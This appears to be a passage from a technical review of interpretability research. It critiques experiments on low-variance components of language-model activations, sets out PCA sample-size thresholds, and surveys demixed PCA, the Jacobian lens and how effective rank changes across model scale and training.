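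Guda concludes that later layers partly repair the rotation. But the angle would also shrink if D grew while the displacement stayed the same, as with the cosine distances in Haggi-Mani and Rish's experiment. For example, if D has length 1, rotating it by about 102° displaces it by 1.55. If D then grows to length 50, the same displacement leaves an angle of at most about 1.8°. Reporting the length of the displacement at each layer, as Vardhan and Teja did for their rotations, would distinguish repair from growth in D.

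Single changes to F did have large effects. Guda compared scrambling F, by shuffling its coordinates and flipping some of their signs, with halving it. Scrambling destroys F's direction but preserves its length, while halving changes only its length. He made each change at one token position, on 84 prompts that included code, mathematics and several languages.

| Change to F | Depth of the changed layer | Output identical to the original | Changed at the first token |
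|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | 12% | 6.1% | 64.8% |
| Halved | 12% | 38.8% | 12.4% |
| Scrambled | 70% | 9.6% | 83.3% |
| Halved | 70% | 47.4% | 28.5% |

In a related test on short questions, scrambling F changed the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of 2.85, compared with 0.047 for halving F and 0.052 for rotating D. Guda infers that F's direction matters much more than its size.

The comparison exaggerates the difference because scrambling moves the activation farther than halving does. A scrambled vector is nearly at right angles to the original, so the squared distance between them is about twice F's energy. For halving, the squared distance is only a quarter of F's energy. KL divergence grows with squared distance for small changes, so this eightfold difference in squared distance could explain part of the sixtyfold difference in effect. Normalisation also makes halving a weak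 test. If F is nearly the whole activation, halving it and then normalising is almost the same as leaving F alone and doubling P, D and S.

Scrambling F also destroys its average, and the experiments on massive activations showed that models can fail badly when they lose a constant. The result doesn't show whether the models needed the differences between prompts or only the part that all prompts share. Subtracting the average, scrambling what is left, and adding the average back would distinguish these possibilities.

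Most of the altered outputs were still coherent, and only 2.5% were failures after early scrambling. Later tokens could still draw on the unaltered activations at the rest of the prompt, which makes this less surprising. In one case, Gemma 27B received the opening of a story in Chinese about a city covered in fog and continued it in English. Such switches occurred in about 2% of trials. Guda considers this case direct evidence that F helps to select the language, but scrambling changes nearly every dimension, so the case doesn't show which part of F was responsible or whether that part was small.

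### Holding F back by one token

Guda also tested whether F has to be up to date. At about 70% depth, he replaced F at each generated token with F from the previous token, and left P, D and S current. Every output in all ten models had changed by the second generated token. In Gemma 9B and Mistral 7B, he also tried F from two, three or five tokens earlier, with the same effect. When he put back the current F, the output was identical to the original, so the replacement procedure itself did not cause the changes.

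This shows that P, D and S don't contain enough information to choose the right next tokens. But Guda fitted D and S to differences between prompts, so they may leave out much of what distinguishes one token from the next. F would then contain that information, even if the information has high variance across tokens. Holding F back would give the later layers much of the previous token's content, which would likely cause a wrong prediction.

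The part of F that stays constant during generation accounted for 30% to 82% of F's energy, depending on the model. Since the older F contains nearly the same constant part, Guda attributes the failure to the part that changes. He notes that freezing one part at a time would test this directly.

To find out whether particular directions matter, Guda applied PCA to the token-to-token changes in F and rotated the leading components at every token. He used 64 directions in nine models and 10 in Mistral 7B. After this rotation, 92.3% of outputs were incoherent, compared with 2.1–9.0% for the other rotations. For example, Mixtral originally answered a baking instruction with numbered steps, but after the rotation it produced word fragments and stray punctuation. Six models gave incoherent outputs on every prompt Guda counted, and the other four did so on 58.8–97.5%.

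The number of directions alone can't explain the collapse, because Mistral 7B failed on most prompts with only 10 directions, fewer than the 12 in D. Their energy might explain it, since F varies most between tokens along these directions, and Guda did not compare them with other directions of equal energy. The rotation may also have moved some of F's constant part, because it turned the values around zero rather than their average.

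The experiment is good evidence that models need components that change quickly from token to token, but it provides little evidence about components that are also small. Lubana and colleagues found that the part of an activation that context doesn't predict has little of the energy but most of the explained variance, and the same could be true of Guda's token-varying directions.

### Prompts of one group are less alike in F

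Guda's prompts came in groups, such as several wordings of one question or several story openings about a decision. Prompts from the same group were more alike than prompts from different groups in D, but less alike in F. This reversal appeared in 27 of 30 combinations of model and prompt set, and in all 30 once he removed the top of F as well.

Guda proposes that F compensates for differences in D and S. Prompts that should lead to similar outputs may differ somewhat in D and S, and F may then have to differ too for the sum to produce similar logits. In the later summary, he says that nothing in the experiments explains the reversal.

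The method can produce such a reversal by itself, because it removes directions fitted to the same prompts that it then compares. Take four prompts in two groups. Let g be the direction that separates the groups, and let q₁ to q₄ be four quirks, one per prompt, all of length one and at right angles to one another and to g:

first group: 10g + q₁ and 10g + q₂

second group: −10g + q₃ and −10g + q₄

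Without g, only the quirks remain, and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0. But PCA doesn't find g exactly. Its first component points along

10g + (q₁ + q₂ − q₃ − q₄)/4

because the average quirk of each group is mixed in with the real difference between the groups. Removing this component leaves (3q₁ − q₂ + q₃ + q₄)/4 for the first prompt and (−q₁ + 3q₂ + q₃ + q₄)/4 for the second. Their cosine similarity is −1/3, while the similarity between prompts from different groups is +1/3. The remainder now looks organised against the groups, although the quirks had no such structure and nothing compensates for anything.

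More generally, if the fitted directions remove all differences between the group averages, the deviations r within a group of m prompts must add up to zero. Expanding the squared length of that sum gives

average of rᵢ·rⱼ over pairs = −(average squared length of r) / (m − 1)

The reversal should be stronger for smaller groups, and Guda's three prompt sets follow this order. For the top of F, he reports the size of the reversal as Cohen's d, the difference between the average similarities divided by the standard deviation of the similarities.

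| Prompt set | Prompts per group | −1/(m − 1) | Average size of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 16 | −0.07 | 0.150 |
| Story openings | 8 | −0.14 | 0.254 |
| Varied texts | 4 | −0.33 | 0.436 |

The last two columns use different scales, so only their order can be compared. Guda attributes the increase to prompt diversity, which also grows from one set to the next, so we can't use these sets to tell the two explanations apart.

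Results for S give the fitting explanation some further support. The story openings had 12 groups, whose averages can differ along at most 11 directions. D had 12 directions on this set, enough for all of these differences, and at about 70% depth the reversal already appeared in S in seven of the ten models. The short questions had 14 groups but only about four directions in D, and the varied texts had 21 groups and at most 12 directions. On those two sets, S showed no reversal in any model. However, the explanation doesn't fully match the results, because at the next-to-last layer S grouped the prompts normally in every model.

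A simple check would be to fit D and S on half of the prompts in each group and measure similarity on the other half. If the reversal still appeared, it would need another explanation. Until someone runs this check, the reversed grouping is weak evidence that F has its own organisation.

### Needed for a task, or for any text?

A model that produces fragments of words can no longer write anything, so the collapse shows that generation needs the rotated directions, but not that they hold information about a particular task. All the repeated rotations used story openings, so there is no second task on which to check whether the damage is selective. The closest sign of task information is the change in framing, such as offering to write a story instead of writing it. This happened mostly when Guda rotated D, which varies more between prompts than the other rotated parts.

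Guda did not rotate the low-variance bulk of F separately, which is the experiment most relevant to low-variance components. Rotating the top of F left the rest in place, scrambling and holding back affected all of F at once, and the token-varying directions were the largest of their kind. Rotating the low-variance bulk separately would also require a control with the same energy.

Guda acknowledges several other limits. His four parts are a way of measuring activations, and he does not claim that models contain four separate modules. The experiments don't identify the attention heads or neurons involved. The random control sometimes overlaps with directions that matter, so it isn't a neutral baseline. He made the repeated rotations at only one depth. He did not try starting from the readout direction of a different token or a random direction, so it is unclear whether removing the predicted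 token's direction makes any difference.

He has published the code and prompts and invited others to test the findings on more models. No reply or independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

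## Do width and scale make small components harder to see?

A small component is harder to find in a wider model if the number of samples and the noise along each direction stay the same. Collecting more samples offsets the extra width. Measurements across models do not show that larger models keep more of their task information in small components.

### Width, parameters and samples

Researchers use "scale" for at least three quantities. Width, d, is the number of entries in the residual stream vector. The parameter count is the number of trained weights. The sample size, n, is the number of activations the analyst has collected, which isn't a property of the model.

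Width and parameter count don't have to rise together. GPT-OSS 120B has about 120 billion parameters, but its stream has only 2,880 dimensions, fewer than the 4,096 in Mistral 7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. The larger model gets its size from 128 parallel sub-networks.

### How many samples PCA needs

Suppose activations have a variance of 1 along every direction except one, which has extra variance θ. With unlimited samples, PCA would rank that direction first however small θ was. With n samples, some of the other directions look more variable than they are, purely by chance. When d and n are both large, the largest variance that PCA finds in pure noise is about

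(1 + √(d/n))²

A standard result in random matrix theory is that the special direction stands out from this noise only if

θ > √(d/n)

Below this threshold, the first component that PCA finds is practically unrelated to the true direction.

| Samples | Width | Largest apparent variance in pure noise | Threshold for θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 4,096 | 27.8 | 4.3 |
| 224 | 8,192 | 49.7 | 6.0 |
| 100,000 | 4,096 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

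Guda's largest prompt set has 224 prompts. With that many samples and a width of 4,096, PCA can find a direction only if its variance is more than five times that of its neighbours.

Even above the threshold, the estimate can be poor. The squared cosine between the direction PCA finds and the true one is about

(1 − d/(nθ²)) / (1 + d/(nθ))

At twice the threshold and a width of 4,096, this is 0.24 for 224 samples and 0.68 for 100,000.

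Doubling the width raises the threshold by a factor of √2, and doubling the number of samples brings it back down. This threshold is in units of the noise along one direction. As a share of the total variance, which is about d, it equals 1/√(nd), so it falls as the model gets wider. With 224 samples, it is 0.10% at a width of 4,096 and 0.07% at 8,192. If a wider model spread the same total noise over more directions, a component of fixed size would be easier to find. Whether width hides small components in real models depends on how the noise and the signal change with width, which the formula doesn't specify.

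### What labels add

An analyst who knows which prompts belong to which class can subtract one class average from the other. Suppose there are two equally large classes whose means are Δ apart, with a standard deviation of σ along every direction. Each average uses n/2 samples, so its error has a variance of 2σ²/n along each direction. The errors of the two averages add up to 4σ²/n per direction, or 4dσ²/n over all d directions. The squared cosine between the estimated difference and the true one is therefore about

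Δ² / (Δ² + 4dσ²/n)

To compare this with PCA, we can set Δ = 2σ. The two class means then lie σ on either side of the overall average, which adds a variance of σ² along the direction between them, so θ = 1.

| Samples (width 4,096) | Squared cosine, PCA without labels | Squared cosine, difference of class averages |
|---|---|---|
| 224 | About 0 | 0.05 |
| 4,096 | About 0 | 0.50 |
| 16,384 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
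| 100,000 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The difference of averages has no threshold and improves steadily with more samples. Labels help most when samples are scarce. With 100,000 samples, PCA does nearly as well without them.

These figures also affect how to read a failed probe or patch. A cut-off halfway between the classes would sort new examples with 84% accuracy along the true direction, but with only about 59% accuracy along a direction estimated from 224 samples. A weak probe may therefore reflect a small sample rather than missing information. The problem is worse for patching, because a patch along an estimate whose squared cosine with the true direction is 0.05 transfers only about 5% of the true difference between the classes. Such a patch could easily have no visible effect even if the model relied on that difference.

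### Real activations are not uniform noise

Real activations have dominant directions, extreme values and correlated coordinates, so the thresholds above are only a guide. The error in a difference of averages depends on the total variance within each class. If one direction holds 90% of that variance, removing it first lets you estimate the difference in the remaining directions equally well with a tenth of the samples. Whitening goes further by rescaling every direction.

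The thresholds also assume that the task direction has more variance than the others. If it has less, no number of samples will put it at the top of a PCA ranking.

Independent samples are also harder to count, because neighbouring tokens from one document share a topic and style. A set of 100,000 tokens from 100 documents therefore contains much less independent evidence than 100,000 tokens from separate documents.

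### Ranking by task or effect instead of variance

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when one large pattern of brain activity hides smaller ones. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2014), in *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas*, developed a version of PCA that uses labels. Ordinary PCA compresses the data X with a matrix D, expands it again with a matrix F, and minimises the error ‖X − FDX‖². Demixed PCA first splits the data by averaging over conditions, for example into a part X_s that varies with the stimulus and a part X_t that varies only with time. It then gives each part its own matrices:

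error = ‖X_s − F_s D_s X‖² + ‖X_t − F_t D_t X‖²

A small stimulus signal gets its own components this way and doesn't have to compete with a large signal that only follows time.

In one experiment, monkeys felt two vibrations three seconds apart and reported which had the higher frequency. About 90% of the signal variance in 832 neurons of the prefrontal cortex was the same whatever the stimulus or decision. Demixed PCA separated the rest into stimulus and decision components. Information about the first vibration was also transient in any one component, appearing in one during that vibration, another during the delay and a third during the second vibration.

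An analyst could apply demixed PCA to a language model by averaging activations by task, answer and position in the prompt. The method would still rank components by variance within each part, and it would show only that the information is present.

Sparse autoencoders can take the model's output into account. Ordinary training minimises the squared error between an activation and its reconstruction, so an error of a given size counts equally in every direction. An analyst can instead put the reconstruction back into the model and train the autoencoder to keep the output distribution unchanged. In the earlier example of a logit that depends on two directions, dropping direction A raises the activation error by 10,000 but the squared logit error by only 1. Dropping direction B raises the activation error by only 1 but the squared logit error by 25. Training on the output would therefore favour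 keeping B, even though ordinary training would favour A.

Training on the output also has weaknesses. If a task depends on one token in 10,000, ignoring that token hardly changes the average loss. The reconstruction might also produce the right output through a different pathway, as in the patching experiments with planted pathways, so the analyst needs to check that later layers behave as usual.

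The Jacobian lens, the method behind the J-space, uses sensitivity directly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it by asking how a small change to a token's activation h(t) would change the final-layer activation at that token and every later one, t′. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change. The researchers averaged it over tokens and 1,000 prompts:

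J = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)]

Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the normal readout gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. Each score measures how strongly the activation tends, on average, to make the model produce that word now or later. J is computed without using the activation's variance, so the lens can detect a small component if the output is sensitive to it.

Two older methods make the same kind of word list. The logit lens applies the readout directly, as if J changed nothing, and works less well in earlier layers. The tuned lens trains a linear map for each layer to match the model's final output. The researchers found that it tends to show the answer early and miss the intermediate steps.

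The Jacobian lens averages over contexts, so it can miss effects that depend on the task. If a direction raises a word's logit by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, its average effect is zero. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its results are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers.

An experiment on line breaks shows that the lens misses one kind of task information. Across eleven passages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 either continued the text with line breaks in the right places or answered questions about a line's length. When it continued the text, numbers almost never appeared in the lens, and swapping the lens directions for counts in the forties with those for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. In one passage, however, the same swap changed the model's stated count from 46 to 65. The model must track the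 count to break lines correctly, and the earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found a six-dimensional subspace that tracked it.

The lens is better suited to some tasks than others. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), deleting the most active J-space contents reduced performance on multi-step reasoning to near zero but left performance on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding facts in a passage roughly unchanged.

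### Effective dimensions in models of different widths

Guda measured participation ratios in ten instruction-tuned models with widths from 2,880 to 8,192. Four pairs of models from the same family help separate width from parameter count. The table shows the ratio for the leading directions along which prompts differ (D) and for what remains (F) after removing D, the next-ranked directions and the predicted token's readout direction.

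| Models | Width | D, short questions | D, story openings | F, short questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B → 27B | 3,584 → 4,608 | 4.7 → 3.8 | 9.3 → 5.9 | 34.0 → 33.0 |
| Llama 8B → 70B | 4,096 → 8,192 | 4.0 → 4.0 | 9.3 → 10.7 | 40.0 → 36.0 |
| Qwen 14B → 72B | 5,120 → 8,192 | 3.7 → 4.3 | 14.3 → 12.8 | 45.7 → 42.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B → 120B | 2,880 → 2,880 | 2.3 → 3.2 | 17.5 → 17.4 | 48.2 → 64.7 |

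Neither D nor F consistently rises with width. Across all ten models, the correlation between width and D on short questions was 0.27, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. Guda also cites Cheng and colleagues (2023), who estimated dimension from distances between neighbouring activations and got values of around 10 for three OPT models with widths from 1,024 to 4,096.

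Guda concludes that wider models have more dimensions available but don't use more of them. The prompts may account for much of this result. The short-question set contains 14 questions, each in 16 versions that combine four binary changes, such as adding irrelevant text or asking for a different output format. If each question and each change added its own fixed vector, the activations would differ along at most 13 + 4 = 17 directions in a model of any width. Guda agrees that the number of things a model must distinguish in a prompt set determines the dimension, so these results don't show how many dimensions a model could use on more varied text.

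The small number of prompts has a milder effect. For independent samples, the measured ratio is roughly related to the true one by

1/measured ratio = 1/true ratio + 1/n

With 224 samples, uniform noise would give a ratio of 208 at a width of 2,880 and 218 at 8,192, so a nearly threefold difference in true dimension would almost disappear. Guda's values are far below these ratios. Correcting for the sample size raises F from 33 to about 39 in Gemma 27B and from 65 to about 91 in GPT-OSS 120B. The true correction could be larger because the prompts are not independent.

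A bigger limitation is that the participation ratio barely responds to small components. Ten directions with a variance of 10 each give a ratio of 10, and adding 4,000 directions with a variance of 0.001 each raises it only to 10.8. A wider model could use all 4,000 new directions for different tasks, and the ratio would hardly change.

### Outliers and model size

If outliers grew with model size, every other component's share of the energy would fall, even if those components stayed the same.

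Dettmers and colleagues reported in 2022 that large outlier features appear throughout transformers from about 6.7 billion parameters. Later results show that bigger models do not always have bigger outliers, and a model's design can matter as much as its size. The massive activations described earlier are smaller in Llama 2 13B than in Llama 2 7B, and an extra normalisation step shrank them without changing the model's size.

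### How the spectrum changes during training

The balance between large and small components also shifts while a model trains, when its width and parameter count are fixed. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), followed Pythia and OLMo models through training. They ran 15,000 pieces of web text through saved versions of each model and analysed the final layer's activation at the last token. Their main measure is an effective rank based on entropy:

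effective rank = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is each principal component's share of the variance. This measure responds more to small components than the participation ratio does. In the example with 4,000 tiny directions, it rises from 10 to about 14.8.

The effective rank fell quickly at the start of training, then grew two- to threefold, and later fell again as variance became concentrated in the leading directions. While the rank grew, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly during the second fall in rank.

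Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a small linear model, but only when some classes were much more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than classes. The common classes separated first. The rare ones separated later and, because there were too few dimensions, had to share directions already in use, which concentrated the variance.

Further training can spread variance more evenly across components or concentrate it in fewer. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuning on example answers and then on preferences between answers raised the effective rank, while reinforcement learning with checkable rewards lowered it. Differences in training can therefore change how much variance the small components hold, even between models of the same size.

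Li and colleagues also measured a model's accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions with four possible answers, after removing either the top principal components or all the smaller ones.

| Model | Intact | Top 50 removed | Only top 50 kept | Only top 10 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 83.5% | 31.8% | 22.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 86.6% | 85.9% | 32.4% | 23.2% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 88.4% | 87.3% | 31.7% | 21.9% |
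| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 90.6% | 32.7% | 20.2% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 95.3% | 95.4% | 32.6% | 19.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 97.0% | 30.8% | 15.5% |

With only the 50 highest-variance directions, the models do little better than the 25% expected from guessing, and removing those directions barely lowers their accuracy. This is good evidence that most of the information these models need to answer science questions lies outside those 50 directions.

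The components left out could still hold much of the variance, though. If the variances fell in proportion to 1/rank, the top 50 of 4,096 components would hold only about half of the total. Keeping only the top components may also have removed part of the average activation, which the readout could need for any task. The experiment used a single benchmark, so it can't show whether the directions left out are specific to science questions. Li and colleagues describe the analysis as preliminary and their findings on training phases as mainly correlational.

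### Can a model report its own small components?

A model might use a component without being able to report it. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues used an experiment modelled on neurofeedback to test whether models can report how active a given direction is. They took short first-person descriptions of moral or immoral behaviour, averaged the activations over each description's tokens, and projected the average onto a chosen direction. They labelled a description 1 if its projection was above the median and 0 otherwise. Llama 3.1 8B was given up to 256 labelled examples in its prompt and had to label a new one.

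The model did better on high-variance principal components than on low-variance ones. It did best on a direction fitted to predict whether the behaviour was moral, so variance was not the only factor. Accuracy rose with the number of examples but stayed well below that of a linear classifier with direct access to the activations.

Part of the difficulty may come from the chosen directions. Ji-An and colleagues computed the principal components from only 600 sentences, though the model's stream has 4,096 dimensions. The least variable direction they tested ranked 512th, and with so few sentences its exact orientation was probably largely due to chance. Labels based on such a direction may not match any topic or meaning the model could recognise in the sentences. The model also had to infer the direction from the labelled examples, so a failure could mean that it couldn't identify the direction,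 even if later layers used the activity along it.

Success is also ambiguous because the labels depend on the sentences, so the model could learn to sort sentences by meaning without monitoring its own activations. Ji-An and colleagues don't claim that the task reveals abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples.

Models can sometimes report low-variance components. In the J-space study, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they might have placed a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. Injecting only the J-space part of a concept vector, despite its small share of the variance, made the model name the concept nearly as often as injecting the lens direction. Injecting the rest of the vector produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength. This suggests that a direction's alignment with the words a model can produce matters more for reporting than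 its share of the variance.

### Comparing smaller and larger models

To show that information is more hidden in larger models, researchers would need to find that the share of task-relevant information outside the large components grows with width, using the same task and enough samples at each width. The detection thresholds concern what an analyst can estimate from limited data. Guda's dimensions describe variance but don't show which parts of it affect an answer. And an outside observer may still be able to detect information in an activation that the model fails to report.

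The SciQ results come closest to the right comparison, and they show no clear trend with size. With the top 50 components, accuracy was 31.8% in Pythia-1B and 32.7% in Pythia-6.9B. Both figures are close to chance, so a difference between the models would be hard to detect. Keeping several hundred components might reveal a difference.

Results from the Jacobian lens also give no evidence that small components are harder to see in larger models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as working out that the animal that spins webs is a spider before giving its number of legs. Replacing the lens direction for the intermediate concept with the direction for another concept changed the answer to match in 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 50 questions,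 the 16-point gap is less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

A separate test used the same small component to check whether the intermediate step was both visible to the lens and able to affect the answer. The researchers estimated each intermediate concept from average activations, without using the lens, and split the result into two parts. Swapping the J-space part, which held roughly 10–15% of the variance, changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest changed it in 28%, or 6% when they held the J-space values for the original concept fixed. Even in a large commercial model, a low-variance component can therefore carry an intermediate step and be readable with the right method.
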